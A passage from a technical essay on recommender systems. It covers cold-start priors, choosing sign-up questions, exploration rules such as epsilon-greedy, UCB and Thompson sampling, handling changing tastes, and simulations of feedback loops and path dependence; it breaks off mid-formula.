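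The contributions of starting information and exploration varied by category. For meat, dairy and eggs, starting information accounted for 21 percent of the full system's purchase rate and exploration for 2 percent. For fruit and vegetables, starting information accounted for 9 percent and exploration for 12 percent. The experiment removed demographics and product attributes together, so it doesn't show what demographics contributed alone. The survey also asked about dietary restrictions, and a vegetarian's answer probably predicts meat purchases much better than age or income does. Some of the gain credited to demographics may therefore come from asking people directly about their tastes.

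A demographic prior can be accurate from the start for users with common interests, because the training data contain many people like them, but it is less accurate for users with niche tastes. Xu discussed this in a December 2025 podcast interview, Data Skeptic's *Cracking the Cold Start Problem*. She said that adding exploration to the method served niche users better and narrowed the gap between the two groups. She gave no figures, and the original paper leaves algorithmic bias to future work, so the size of this effect is unknown. The direction makes sense, since users whom the prior describes poorly have more to gain from a system that looks for evidence against it.

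Leaving out demographics does not necessarily help minorities. *Ethical Bandits*, a paper on digital marketing, argues that banning sensitive demographic data can make a bandit treat minority customers worse, because the bandit increasingly favours the items that sell best overall. But Cui, Zhang and Lee (2025) warn that filling gaps in new users' records with other data about them often introduces additional biases. Both can be true, because belonging to a demographic minority is different from having a minority taste. If older users tend to like opera, a prior based on age helps an older opera lover and hurts a teenage one.

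### Which questions tell users apart

A service can also ask new users to rate a few items when they sign up. Most people can rate popular items, but if nearly everyone likes a film, learning that a new user likes it too reveals little about their taste.

Rajapakse (2026), in *Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Trinity College Dublin, makes this precise. The method sorts existing users into groups with similar ratings and then tries to find a new user's group with as few questions as possible. The power of item $v$ to separate group $g$ from group $h$ is

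$$\Gamma_{g,h}(v)=\frac{\big(\mu(g,v)-\mu(h,v)\big)^2}{\sigma^2(g,v)},$$

where $\mu(g,v)$ is the average rating that group $g$ gives the item and $\sigma^2(g,v)$ is the variance of ratings within the group. Suppose two groups give a popular film averages of 4.4 and 4.2 and a divisive film averages of 4.2 and 2.4, all with a standard deviation of 1. The popular film has a $\Gamma$ of 0.04 and the divisive one 3.24. If ratings are independent, it takes 81 films like the popular one to provide as much information as one rating of the divisive film.

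Rajapakse chooses questions by Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs. Before each question, the program draws a hypothetical user from the groups that currently seem likely, simulates that user's answers to possible sequences of questions, and checks whether those answers would identify the user's group. It then concentrates on the sequences that succeed most often and asks the real user the first question from the most promising one. After the real user answers, it updates the group probabilities and searches again.

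Rajapakse tested the method on film ratings from Netflix and MovieLens, book ratings from Goodreads and joke ratings from Jester. The baselines used popular items, best-rated items, a decision tree that picks each question based on the previous answers, or a bandit method that also uses items that separate groups. The table shows the share of simulated new users that each method assigned to the correct group out of 16 Netflix groups.

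| Method of choosing films | 5 ratings | 15 ratings | 25 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 26% | 43% | 59% |
| Best rated | 28% | 51% | 65% |
| Decision tree | 57% | 63% | 63% |
| Bandit | 45% | 85% | 91% |
| Tree search | 65% | 92% | 97% |

Five films chosen by tree search identified a user's group more often than 25 popular ones did. The advantage was smaller for books, where five chosen titles gave 55 percent accuracy and 15 popular ones gave 57 percent.

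The decision tree shows path dependence within a sign-up form. Each answer sends the user down one branch, so an early answer that is unusual for the user's group can put them in the wrong group, and later answers can't correct this. Rajapakse attributes the tree's errors to such variation within groups. Tree search instead combines all the ratings into a probability for each group, so later answers can outweigh an unusual one, and the same ratings give the same probabilities in any order.

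These results depend on favourable assumptions. Rajapakse generated each new user's ratings from the same group averages and variances that the method uses, and in the main tests every user could rate every film, though real people haven't seen most films. In a further test with four Netflix groups, simulated users rated only about two of the ten films they were shown, and accuracy fell from 99 to 65 percent. Treating each skipped film as evidence about the user's group raised accuracy to 93 percent, because some groups were more likely than others to rate a given film.

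Asking about popular items works better when the number of answers matters. Li, Sonboli and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Implications of Data Minimization in Deep Collaborative Filtering*, used MovieLens data on 5,536 users and 2,910 films. They hid most of each user's record, leaving a typical user with about four known films, and then asked about 20 more at a time. Simulated users responded only to films they had rated in the original data. For all three recommendation models, asking about popular films produced more accurate recommendations at every step than asking about random ones. In the first few steps, it also worked better than asking about the films the model expected the user to like.

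Li and colleagues suggest that for one of the models, popular films did well partly because they also dominated the test data. Their measure therefore rewards predicting popular choices, while Rajapakse's rewards only telling users apart. Questions about popular films also tended to produce the widest gaps in recommendation quality between groups. On a 0-to-1 scale for the quality of a recommendation list, the gap between men and women at the first step was about 0.06 with popular films and 0.01 to 0.02 with random ones. The gap was smaller with random films partly because everyone received poorer recommendations.

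A good question is therefore one that users are likely to be able to answer and whose answers distinguish them from each other. If 90 percent of users know the popular film in the example above, the divisive film is still the better question as long as more than about 1 percent know it. But that figure doesn't account for users' patience, and a form full of unfamiliar titles may drive people away before they answer anything.

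A service can also let people describe their tastes in their own words and have a language model turn the description into a prior. Suppose a new user writes "I'm trying to eat better" and the model estimates a 60 percent chance that she is a cooking fan. If she isn't one, four ignored clips bring the estimate back below the original 10 percent. If the model had estimated 99 percent, it would take ten ignored clips. The model's confidence therefore matters as much as its guess, and the service should check that confidence against what users later do, since language models can infer more than a remark supports.

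### What to show first

Many services skip the initial questions and learn from how users respond to the first recommendations. *User Cold-start Problem in Multi-armed Bandits* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2023) found that bandit systems typically begin with random or popular items and that their later performance depends directly on these first choices. The paper's alternative, Warm-Starting Contextual Bandits, selects items that are likely both to please the user and to provide information about them. In experiments in three domains, it did better in the long run than ten existing methods, by a statistically significant margin.

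Two earlier studies by the same group tested mixing exploration and exploitation in the first recommendations. *The impact of first recommendations based on exploration or exploitation approaches* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2020) varied only the first recommendations, then continued with the same set of bandit methods. Starting with a mixture improved later results without requiring more effort from users. *A contextual approach to improve the user's experience in interactive recommendation systems* (Silva, Werneck and colleagues, 2021) built the mixture from popular items and high-entropy items, meaning those whose ratings vary widely from person to person. This beat seven other methods on three datasets.

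The 2020 design resembles a matched-copy test because it changes the opening and keeps the learning method the same. But it compares average performance, so it shows that a bad start does lasting harm without showing how many individual profiles stayed wrong. Entropy is also a cruder measure than $\Gamma$. A film's ratings can vary widely because two groups disagree about it or because everyone rates it erratically, and only the disagreement between groups helps place a new user.

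Rajapakse also proposes RLT4Rec, a system with no separate start-up phase. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which takes the sequence of the user's items and ratings so far and outputs the next item to show. According to the thesis, it performs better for new users than tree search and handles large catalogues more easily. Because the same network makes every recommendation, a service does not have to decide when a user stops being new.

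### Discounting accidental signals

So far, we have given every click full weight, but a service can also look for signs that a particular click was accidental. In the two-group example, one click raises the probability that the user is a cooking fan from 10 to 55 percent. The calculations below build on that example and use assumed rates, so they illustrate how each method works but not how large its effect would be on a real service.

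*Watch time.* Suppose 80 percent of fans' clicks lead to more than 30 seconds of viewing, but only 20 percent of other users' clicks do. A click followed by a long view raises the probability that the user is a fan to 83 percent, and one followed by a quick exit raises it to 23 percent. A strict 30-second threshold would discard the short view, even though it is weak evidence of interest. A fixed threshold also favours long videos, and it can't detect when a video is playing in an empty room or when the father watches the carp clip to the end on his daughter's account.

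If the service shows ten cooking clips, 40 percent of users who aren't fans will click at least once, but only 9 percent will click at least twice. Waiting for a second click before treating a user as a fan removes most false alarms. A fan will need about two extra showings on average, provided that the service keeps showing cooking clips, which a greedy service may not do.

Repeated clicks within a session are weaker evidence of a user's interests if they have a common cause. If the father picks five fishing clips in one evening, a system that starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior raises its estimate for fishing from 0.10 to 0.40. Counting at most one click per topic per session limits the rise to 0.18, but the system then learns more slowly about a new user who spends her whole first evening on something she loves. In the grocery experiment, Xu and colleagues updated recommendations only between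 weekly visits. They did not compare this with more frequent updates, and they list the best frequency as an open question.

*Confirmation.* The service can ask whether the user wants more cooking clips. If 95 percent of answers are accurate, a "no" lowers the probability from 55 to 6 percent and a "yes" raises it to 96. Rajapakse cites measurement studies in which people rated the same item several times. Those who gave it 1 or 5 out of 5 tended to stick to their rating, while those who gave it 3 or 4 often switched between the two. Asking again about the same clip can therefore catch a misclick, but it reveals little more about the user's tastes. A question about a different cooking clip would be more useful. Since each question interrupts the user, it makes sense to ask only when the answer would change what the service shows.

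All four methods guard against false signs of interest, which later showings tend to correct. As with the greedy rule, false signs of disinterest can do more lasting harm. If a cooking fan ignores her first cooking clip because the phone rings, her estimated click rate for cooking falls from 0.10 to 0.075, which may be enough for other topics to replace cooking. If they do, the estimate stays there until she searches for cooking or the service shows her another cooking clip as exploration. A service can reduce this risk by giving little weight to a skip when the clip was barely on screen.

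## Choosing how much to explore and for how long

A greedy service that drops cooking after one ignored clip will return to it only if some rule makes it explore. Three standard rules do this, but they differ in how quickly they return to cooking and how many clicks they lose by exploring. We can compare them using the earlier example of a user who clicks on 60 percent of cooking clips and 40 percent of travel clips. Suppose she ignored her first cooking clip and clicked on her first travel clip, as 16 percent of such users do.

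### Three rules that bring a topic back

*Epsilon-greedy* follows the greedy rule except that in each round, with a small probability $\varepsilon$, the service picks one of its $K$ topics at random. A topic that is not the current favourite therefore appears with probability $\varepsilon/K$.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and two topics, cooking appears once in 40 rounds on average. The user then has a 60 percent chance of clicking, which would raise cooking's average from 0 to 1/2. Travel's average has usually fallen to around 0.4 by then, so after a click the greedy part of the rule starts showing cooking again.

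*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) rules add a bonus to each topic's average, and the bonus is larger for topics with less evidence. The best-known version, UCB1, shows the topic with the highest value of

$$\frac{S_a}{N_a}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $t$ is the number of the round, $N_a$ is how often topic $a$ has appeared and $S_a$ is how many clicks it got. In round 3, both topics have a bonus of 1.48, so travel wins with its average of 1. Each further travel clip shrinks travel's bonus, while cooking's grows slowly with $t$. By round 5, travel's bonus is 1.04 and cooking's is 1.79. Cooking comes back in that round unless the user has clicked on all three travel clips so far, and even if she clicks on every travel clip, it comes back in round 7.

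*Thompson sampling* keeps a Beta distribution for each topic, like the priors in the previous section. In each round, the service draws one random click rate from each distribution, shows the topic with the highest draw and updates that topic's distribution with the result. If both topics start from Beta(1, 1), cooking now has Beta(1, 2) and travel Beta(2, 1). Cooking gets the higher draw with probability

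$$\int_0^1 2(1-x)\,x^2\,dx=\frac{1}{6}.$$

As evidence about travel builds up, travel's draws settle near 0.4 and cooking's chance of being shown rises to $0.6^2 = 0.36$. If the user had ignored ten cooking clips instead of one, the chance would be $0.6^{11}$, or about once in 275 rounds. Thompson sampling therefore retries a topic less often as the evidence against it grows. Epsilon-greedy would show cooking once in 40 rounds whether the user had ignored one clip or ten.

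Large companies often use a fourth rule, inverse gap weighting, which works with any model that predicts clicks. In a common form, every topic except the predicted favourite gets probability $1/(K+\gamma g)$, where $g$ is the gap between its predicted click rate and the favourite's, and the favourite gets the remaining probability. The predicted loss from exploring any one topic is therefore less than $1/\gamma$ clicks per round, however low its predicted click rate. Foster and Rakhlin list Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the companies documented as using this rule or SquareCB, the algorithm built on it.

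### What exploration costs

Suppose the profile is right and the service usually shows cooking. If it chooses at random in 5 percent of rounds, it shows travel on average once in 40 rounds and loses 0.2 clicks each time, or 0.005 clicks per round. The greedy rule's average loss, calculated earlier, was 0.032 clicks per round, more than six times as much.

On average, exploration loses $\varepsilon/2$ times the gap between the topics, and the greedy rule loses the gap times its chance of getting stuck, so the size of the gap does not affect which does better. In the long run, choosing at random 5 percent of the time therefore beats the greedy rule whenever the chance of getting stuck is above 2.5 percent. After five trial showings of each topic, that chance was still at least 5.8 percent.

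Recovery takes time, however. If the service relies on random choice alone, it needs about 800 rounds, or 80 days at ten clips a day, to gather 20 observations of cooking. With 20 observations, cooking's average would be above 0.4 with 94 percent probability. The switch to cooking usually comes sooner, because one or two clicks can be enough, but cooking may then have another bad run and fall behind again. If travel's average stays at 0.4, cooking takes the lead permanently after about six random showings, spread over about 230 rounds. A user with the unlucky start loses about 45 clicks before she recovers. Averaged over all users, the loss in the first thousand rounds is about 12 clicks, compared with 32 under the greedy rule, counting only mistakes that begin this way.

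These figures get much worse with more topics. With 50 topics and the same 5 percent, each neglected topic appears once in a thousand rounds, so 20 observations take 20,000 rounds, or about five and a half years at ten clips a day. Purely random choice is therefore a poor way to find one forgotten interest in a large catalogue. Favouring topics with little evidence helps, as does choosing which topics to retry based on what similar users like.

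### Fixed and decaying schedules

A fixed rate of exploration keeps costing the same long after the service has learned what it needs. *A Privacy Budgeting Framework for Online Experimentation* (2026) proves a general bound for $k$ options and a constant exploration rate $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le \varepsilon T+4\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{\varepsilon}}\,\sqrt{T\log T}.$$

The first term, the loss from exploring, grows in proportion to $T$, while the second, the loss from mistakes caused by imprecise estimates, grows more slowly.

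If tastes are stable, the service can avoid this by exploring less over time, for example with $\varepsilon_t = \min(1, c/t)$. The total number of random rounds then grows only with the logarithm of $T$. The table shows how often random choice selects the worse of the two topics and how many clicks the service loses as a result when the profile is right.

| Rounds | Fixed at 5 percent | Decaying, $c = 20$ | Decaying, $c = 1$ |
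|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25 showings, 5 clicks | 49 showings, 10 clicks | 4 showings, 0.7 clicks |
| 10,000 | 250 showings, 50 clicks | 72 showings, 14 clicks | 5 showings, 1.0 clicks |
| 100,000 | 2,500 showings, 500 clicks | 95 showings, 19 clicks | 6 showings, 1.2 clicks |

With $c = 20$, the service explores more at first, when mistakes are most likely, and avoids nearly all of the later loss from exploring. With $c = 1$, exploration causes almost no loss, but four showings in a thousand rounds will often be too few to correct a mistake.

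*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) tested these rules on 100 random sets of click rates, with 5,000 simulated runs of each set. The table gives the average regret in clicks for two options with click rates anywhere between 1 and 99 percent.

| Rule | 1,200 rounds | 3,200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 42.5 | 112 |
| Epsilon-greedy, fixed at 10 percent | 23.4 | 56.1 |
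| Epsilon-greedy, decaying, $c = 1$ | 18.6 | 41.9 |
| UCB1 | 21.4 | 32.6 |
| Thompson sampling | 6.0 | 7.9 |

The decaying schedule did better than the fixed one here but much worse on a second set of problems, where its regret after 3,200 rounds was 67.2, compared with 29.2 for the fixed schedule. Most click rates in that set were close to one third. The greedy rule makes more mistakes when options are similar and clicks are rare, and a schedule with $c = 1$ tries each option at random only about four times in 3,200 rounds. A decaying schedule is therefore better in the long run only if it starts with enough exploration.

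UCB1, by contrast, explores too much early on. For the cooking and travel user, its bonuses lead it to show travel in about 130 of the first thousand rounds, which loses 26 clicks. By 100,000 rounds it has shown travel only about 500 times, so it loses far fewer clicks than a fixed 5 percent rate, but few users stay that long. Thompson sampling did far better over both horizons, and a service with stable users and few options has little reason to prefer the other rules in the table.

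### Why a fixed budget always leaves some risk

It is tempting to explore for a set period and then stop. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that this always leaves a constant chance of permanent error. In their example, the best of $K$ options has a click rate of $1/2+\Delta$ and all the others have 1/2. The service tries each option $L$ times and is greedy from then on. With probability at least

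$$\left(\tfrac12-\Delta\right)^{L}\left(1-\left(1-2^{-L}\right)^{K-1}\right),$$

the best option gets no clicks in its trial while some other option gets a click every time, and the service never returns to the best one. The expression doesn't contain $T$, so running the service for longer doesn't reduce it, and regret grows in proportion to $T$.

For $\Delta = 0.1$ and three trials of each option, the bound is 0.8 percent with two options and 6.4 percent with 50, because among 50 options at least one is almost certain to have a lucky start. The result extends to any fixed-length exploration schedule that doesn't depend on the data. A longer schedule makes the constant smaller but never zero.

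The same paper proves that greedy choice is enough with full feedback. For example, a shop that observes each day's demand can calculate what it would have earned with any stock level.

A limited budget can also fall short because there is too much to try. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (2026) studies exploration that must end before exploitation begins, and separates the loss due to the budget from the loss due to using it badly. In one of its examples, even the best policy has a loss of $e^{-1/2}-e^{-1}$, or about 0.24. The same number arises if each of $n$ topics has a $1/n$ chance of being one the user loves and the service can try half of them. For large $n$, the chance that at least one such topic exists is $1-e^{-1}$, but the chance of finding one is $1-e^{-1/2}$. Choosing a different half would not improve that chance, since the topics all look alike beforehand.

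Zhou and colleagues accept the risk of permanent error and argue that it need not matter over a limited period. Their rule is greedy but ranks topics by

$$\frac{S_a+\alpha}{N_a+\beta},$$

which has the same form as the estimate from a Beta prior. They choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that the starting value is at least as high as the best topic's click rate, which means that every topic has to disappoint the service several times before it drops out. For two topics with click rates $p_1 > p_2$, the approximate chance of ending on the worse one is

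$$\tfrac12\exp\!\left(-\frac{2(\alpha-p_1\beta)(p_1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}\right),$$

and the one-off cost of the extra trials is about $\alpha-p_1\beta$ clicks. A stronger prior thus reduces the risk exponentially while the cost rises only in proportion.

For the cooking and travel user over a thousand rounds, the best setting with $\beta = 0$ is $\alpha \approx 3$, which adds three imaginary clicks to each topic. The chance of ending on travel is then about 0.3 percent, and the expected loss is under 4 clicks. This calculation uses click rates that a real service wouldn't have. Zhou and colleagues also built a version that estimates the rates as it runs, without being given the horizon. In the simulations, its regret averaged 10 percent below that of the best of 13 standard methods, including Thompson sampling.

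The simulations had at most five options with constant click rates, so they are weak evidence about a catalogue of thousands. Even if only 0.3 percent of users end up with the wrong profile, that is 3,000 people in every million. Once real showings outweigh the imaginary clicks, the rule stops exploring, which is a serious weakness if tastes change.

### When tastes change

The case for reducing exploration over time depends on the user's tastes staying stable. Suppose a user begins to like a neglected topic after 10,000 rounds. With the fixed 5 percent schedule, the system still gathers 20 observations in about 800 rounds, but with the decaying schedule with $c = 20$, it now needs about 64,000 rounds. Foster and Rakhlin do not cover changing environments in their account of exploration, though they note that these matter in practice. The two usual remedies are to discount old evidence gradually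 and to look for signs of change. Simple calculations show the drawbacks of each.

A service can gradually forget old observations of a topic by multiplying their weight by a factor $\gamma$ below 1 whenever a new one arrives. All observations then lose influence as they age, including early ones that were due to chance. The table shows the effect for a topic with a true click rate of 60 percent.

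| $\gamma$ | Showings to move halfway to a new taste | Typical error of the estimate when tastes are stable | Weight of an observation 100 showings later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 11 points | less than 0.01 percent |
| 0.99 | 69 | 3.5 points | 37 percent |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1.1 points | 90 percent |

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the service follows a new taste within a day or two, but its estimates vary so much that it will often confuse a 60 percent topic with a 40 percent one. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the estimates are steady but take more than two months to move halfway toward a new taste, even if the service shows the topic ten times a day.

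Forgetting helps a topic that the service has stopped showing only when combined with a rule that responds to the amount of evidence. If cooking has no clicks from one showing, fading reduces the weight of that showing, but the average stays at 0, so the greedy rule would still never show it.

A service using Thompson sampling, for example, could multiply the evidence on every topic by 0.99 in each round. After ten ignored clips, cooking has a 0.4 percent chance of appearing in the next round. If it then stays out of the feed for 200 rounds, the ten ignored clips count as only 1.3, and the chance rises to 30 percent. However, the service also keeps retrying topics the user actually dislikes. If she never clicks on cooking, it still appears in about 5 percent of rounds for as long as she uses the service, which reduces her clicks by 0.02 per round.

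*Detecting change.* A service can instead keep all its evidence until recent behaviour looks different, then start afresh. Suppose a user has been clicking on 60 percent of cooking clips, and the service checks each batch of 50. If it resets her profile whenever she clicks on 22 or fewer, it has a 77 percent chance of catching a fall to 40 percent in the first full batch after the change. It also resets a profile that is still accurate about once in 62 batches, or every ten months at ten cooking clips a day. Lowering the limit to 19 clicks reduces false resets to one in ten years, but also reduces the chance of catching the fall in one batch to 45 percent.

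This method detects when a user tires of something she sees often, but not when she becomes interested in something she never sees, because her reactions to the usual clips may stay the same. It can detect changes in her interest in neglected topics only as fast as exploration provides evidence about them. Each reset also creates a new cold start.

### Experiments on real users

Google's work is the best-known attempt to measure the value of exploration on a live service. *Values of Exploration in Recommender Systems* (2021) introduced several ways of adding exploration to a recommender trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring. It measured their effects on the accuracy, diversity, novelty and serendipity (being both unexpected and welcome) of recommendations. The live experiments ran on a platform with billions of users. The researchers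 used the number of casual users who became core users as a sign of long-term satisfaction, and they linked serendipity to improvement on this measure. This measure is more informative than a count of clicks, but a user can become more active even if their earlier profile was accurate.

Google researchers later found that ordinary A/B tests, which compare randomly chosen groups of users, often show exploration having no effect on engagement or even reducing it. One reason is that both groups share a catalogue. If exploration in one group uncovers a good new video, the system soon recommends it to the other group too, and the difference between them shrinks. The researchers therefore divided the catalogue as well as the users, measured how many more videos found an audience, and linked that increase to users' long-term experience. The increase reflects what a platform learns about its videos,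 but it isn't evidence that exploration also corrects what the platform has wrongly learned about a person.

*An Industrial Framework for Personalized Serendipitous Recommendation in E-commerce* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reports small gains from a model that looks for serendipitous products on the Chinese shopping site JD.com. In an online A/B test, the number of products users saw rose by 0.54 percent and their average number of clicks by 0.8 percent. Users saw 3.23 percent more novel products, but clicks on novel products rose by only 1.38 percent, so these products got about 1.8 percent fewer clicks per showing. The model picks novel products it predicts the user will like, so the trial is better evidence about well-chosen novelty than about the random exploration in the calculations above.

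The grocery experiment by Xu and colleagues, described earlier, isolates the effect of exploration better, although it used a simulated shop. Exploration raised the purchase rate by about 8 percent in relative terms. This gain is large compared with the one at JD.com, perhaps because all the participants were new and the system had the most to learn about them.

None of these experiments gave users a wrong early signal and then tested whether exploration corrected it. They suggest that exploration can improve a service on average, but the evidence that it corrects early mistakes for individual users still comes mostly from theory and simulation.

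### The burden on the present user

Exploration can make today's feed worse. *An Empirical Analysis on Transparent Algorithmic Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Kim, 2021) notes that items chosen for exploration often don't match the user's interests, and that systems mix them into the recommendations without identifying them. At ten clips a day, the 5 percent rule for two topics shows an unwanted clip about once every four days, which seems tolerable. The burden could be considerable with a larger share of exploration, or with products and news instead of short clips.

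Exploration also burdens users who don't benefit from it. In the two-topic example, users whose profiles are already right lose 0.005 clicks per round and gain nothing, while the minority with wrong profiles get nearly all the benefit. Someone who leaves after a week may lose clicks without ever benefiting. Thompson sampling reduces this unfairness because it explores less as its evidence about a user grows. Labelling the exploratory items would at least let users know why those items appear, and help them skip a bad one without concluding that the whole feed has got worse.

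Exploration's losses also show up in engagement figures before its gains. If 5 percent of clips are chosen at random across 50 topics, the full loss appears on the first day. In a four-week test at ten clips a day, only 24 percent of users who are missing out on a particular topic will see even one clip about it. A company that judges exploration by such a test would probably abandon it, even if it would be worthwhile over a year. But this argument could excuse almost any disappointing result, so a company that relies on it should say in advance how large a gain it expects and when.

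### What users learn about their own tastes

All the rules so far concern what the system learns, but users also learn what they like by trying things. A good recommender can lead them to experiment less. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, find that personalized algorithms make users better off but leave them knowing less about their own preferences.

In one model, a user is unsure how much she values a product's features. She can see some features in advance, such as a film's genre, but discovers others only by watching. A self-exploring user chooses by Thompson sampling on the features she can see and updates her beliefs after each film. A dependent user watches whatever the system recommends and updates her beliefs the same way. The system can also use other people's ratings, which carry information about the hidden features. The self-exploring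 user's regret therefore grows at least in proportion to time, while the dependent user's grows more slowly, so relying on the system is rational.

Rafieian and Zuo then applied this to the MovieLens ratings. They selected a small group of people who had rated many films and set aside 20 of each person's rated films. Because they knew the person's actual ratings for these films, they could measure how far each choice fell short of the best available film without having to predict any ratings. The recommender used matrix factorization, a standard method that describes each user and each film with a short list of numbers.

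The recommender soon did better than self-exploring users, even those who knew their own preferences from the start. *Counterfactual regret*, the regret a user would incur in each period if she had to choose without the system, measures the downside of relying on it. Dependent users had low actual regret but higher counterfactual regret than self-exploring users, because they had learned less about what they liked.

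The proposed remedy is to randomly make the recommender unavailable for a share of the time. When that share was small, users learned almost as much as those who explored on their own and lost only a little welfare. Unlike with epsilon-greedy, the user chooses for herself during these periods. Her choices could also give the service evidence that doesn't depend on its earlier recommendations, which would help it notice a topic it had wrongly dropped.

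The study used real people's ratings but simulated their learning. Actual users might not update their beliefs so carefully, and they might close the app when the recommendations disappear. People who rate hundreds of films are also unusual. The result still matters for lock-in, because a user who has never found out that she likes cooking depends on the service to show it to her, while one who already knows can search for it, whatever her profile contains.

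## Simulating many rounds of recommendation

Researchers can easily use simulations to test whether the effect of a wrong early signal lasts, because they decide what each simulated user truly likes and can give two copies of the same user different first clicks. They have simulated recommendation loops for more than a decade, but nearly always to study whether feeds become narrower rather than whether the effects of early errors last.

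### A simulation that can detect path dependence

A suitable simulation needs the following steps.

1. *Set the true tastes.* Give every simulated user a fixed click rate for each topic and hide these rates from the recommender.
2. *Choose a clicking rule.* Clicks should depend on taste as well as on position in the list, and the user must be able to ignore everything. If users always accept something, the recommender gets little sign that a profile is wrong.
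3. *Choose the recommender and the retraining interval.* The interval affects how much evidence goes into the first personal profile. In the cooking and travel example, waiting until each topic has had five showings instead of one lowers the calculated chance of getting stuck from 26 to 6 percent.
4. *Make matched copies.* Force the first few clicks of the two copies to differ, then let both follow the same clicking rule. Each copy needs its own simulated service, since a shared model would carry one copy's clicks into the other's feed.
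5. *Make pairs with identical first clicks* as a baseline for chance differences, including any randomness in training.
6. *Add an unpersonalized control*, in which everyone gets the same mix of topics.
7. *Record overlap and benefit* after every retraining.

The Jaccard index is a convenient measure of overlap. It divides the number of items in both lists by the number in at least one of them, so two lists of ten that share five items score 5/15, or 0.33. The effect of the first clicks at time $t$ is then

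$$E_t = J_t^{\text{same}} - J_t^{\text{different}},$$

where the two terms are the average overlap in pairs with the same first clicks and in pairs with different ones. If $E_t$ falls to zero, the first clicks no longer make a systematic difference to the feed. If it levels off above zero, their effect has lasted at least as long as the run. Benefit is the number of clicks per round that the user's true tastes imply.

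We already know what such a simulation would find for the greedy rule with two topics. If one copy of the user ignores cooking and clicks on travel at the start, and the other does the reverse, the first then sees only travel and averages 0.4 clicks per round, while the second sees only cooking and averages 0.6. A control that alternates between the topics averages 0.5, so the first copy would be better off without personalization. If the service instead picks at random 5 percent of the time, cooking takes a permanent lead in the first copy's feed after about 230 rounds. A run of 100 rounds would then look like lock-in, while a run of 2,000 would show a recovery.

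The simulation should also vary the number of forced clicks and include forced skips, because false signs of disinterest can do more lasting damage than false signs of interest. A second version can let tastes respond to exposure. Any extra persistence in that version comes from changes in the user's tastes as well as from the system's estimate of them.

### Early simulations without changing tastes

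Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, came close to testing for lock-in, but for films rather than people. In each step, every user replaced their oldest film with a new one. A parameter controlled whether the recommendations favoured popular or obscure films. They measured inequality in the films' popularity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all films are equally popular and approaches 1 if one film gets all the attention. On MovieLens data, the coefficient started at 0.67, rose to 0.88 when recommendations favoured popular films and fell to 0.31 when they favoured obscure ones.

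They then changed the parameter partway through. A system with low inequality moved all the way to high inequality, but a system with high inequality recovered only partly. This dependence on past states is called *hysteresis*. Zeng and colleagues link it to lost information, because once a film has lost its viewers, the recommender has no data from which to recommend it again. A topic that disappears from one person's feed could be lost in the same way, though they did not test this.

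In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users whose true tastes stayed fixed, and included a random recommender and an ideal one that knew those tastes. Users chose items based on what they knew of each item's value and its position in the ranking, with the tenth position counting 16 percent as much as the first. To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the most similar other user and compared the overlap in what the two consumed with the overlap under ideal recommendations.

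When the recommenders trained only once, users became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When the recommenders retrained in every round, the excess similarity kept growing without a matching gain in benefit. Users who lost the most benefit tended to become the most like their neighbours. Users' tastes never changed, so the effect came entirely from the loop between recommendations and data.

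In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) examined whether feedback loops affect some groups of users more than others. They ran three algorithms for 20 rounds on MovieLens data in which women made up 28 percent of users. Women's recorded genre preferences moved further from their starting point than men's did, towards those of the mostly male initial population. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the system's record of users changed, not the users' actual tastes. Part of the difference may arise because women started with an average of 144 ratings and men with 174, so the same number of new ratings shifts a woman's profile slightly more.

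### When exposure changes tastes

In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) also modeled changes in users' tastes. They use "filter bubble" only for the system's selection of limited content, and "echo chamber" for a change in the user, whose interest in something grows or shrinks through repeated exposure. This distinction lets them first study a user who sees the same item repeatedly, and then study what the recommender adds.

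The user's interest in item $a$ at step $t$ is a number $\mu_t(a)$, which is positive if she likes it. She clicks with probability $1/(1+e^{-\mu_t(a)})$, or 50 percent at an interest of 0 and 73 percent at an interest of 1. In the simulations, each showing then changes her interest:

$$\mu_{t+1}(a)=\mu_t(a)+\begin{cases}\delta(a) & \text{if she clicks}\\ -\delta(a) & \text{if she does not.}\end{cases}$$

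Jiang and colleagues call her interests *weakly degenerate* if their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit, even if they later come back. Her interests are *strongly degenerate* if the distance eventually exceeds any limit and stays above it. By the first theorem, interest in an item that keeps appearing is weakly degenerate if it always has a chance of rising when above some level and of falling when below it. By the second theorem, the interest is strongly degenerate if two further conditions hold. Each change in interest must be no larger than some maximum size, and at extreme levels of interest the average change must be outwards by at least a fixed amount.

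When $\delta$ is positive, the update rule meets all these conditions. The average step is $\delta\tanh(\mu/2)$, so both liking and dislike tend to strengthen. The paper applies the second theorem to every item in its simulations, but it draws $\delta$ from between −0.01 and 0.01, and the theorem doesn't cover negative values. With a negative $\delta$, a click lowers interest, as when a user gets tired of something, and the average step moves interest back towards zero. At $\delta=-0.01$, interest mostly stays within about 0.2 of zero. Runaway tastes therefore depend on the assumption that clicks strengthen interest.

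With a positive $\delta$, the model also contains path dependence, which the paper doesn't measure. If an item keeps appearing, a standard approximation gives the chance that interest ends up growing without limit as

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_0}{\sqrt{\delta}}\right),$$

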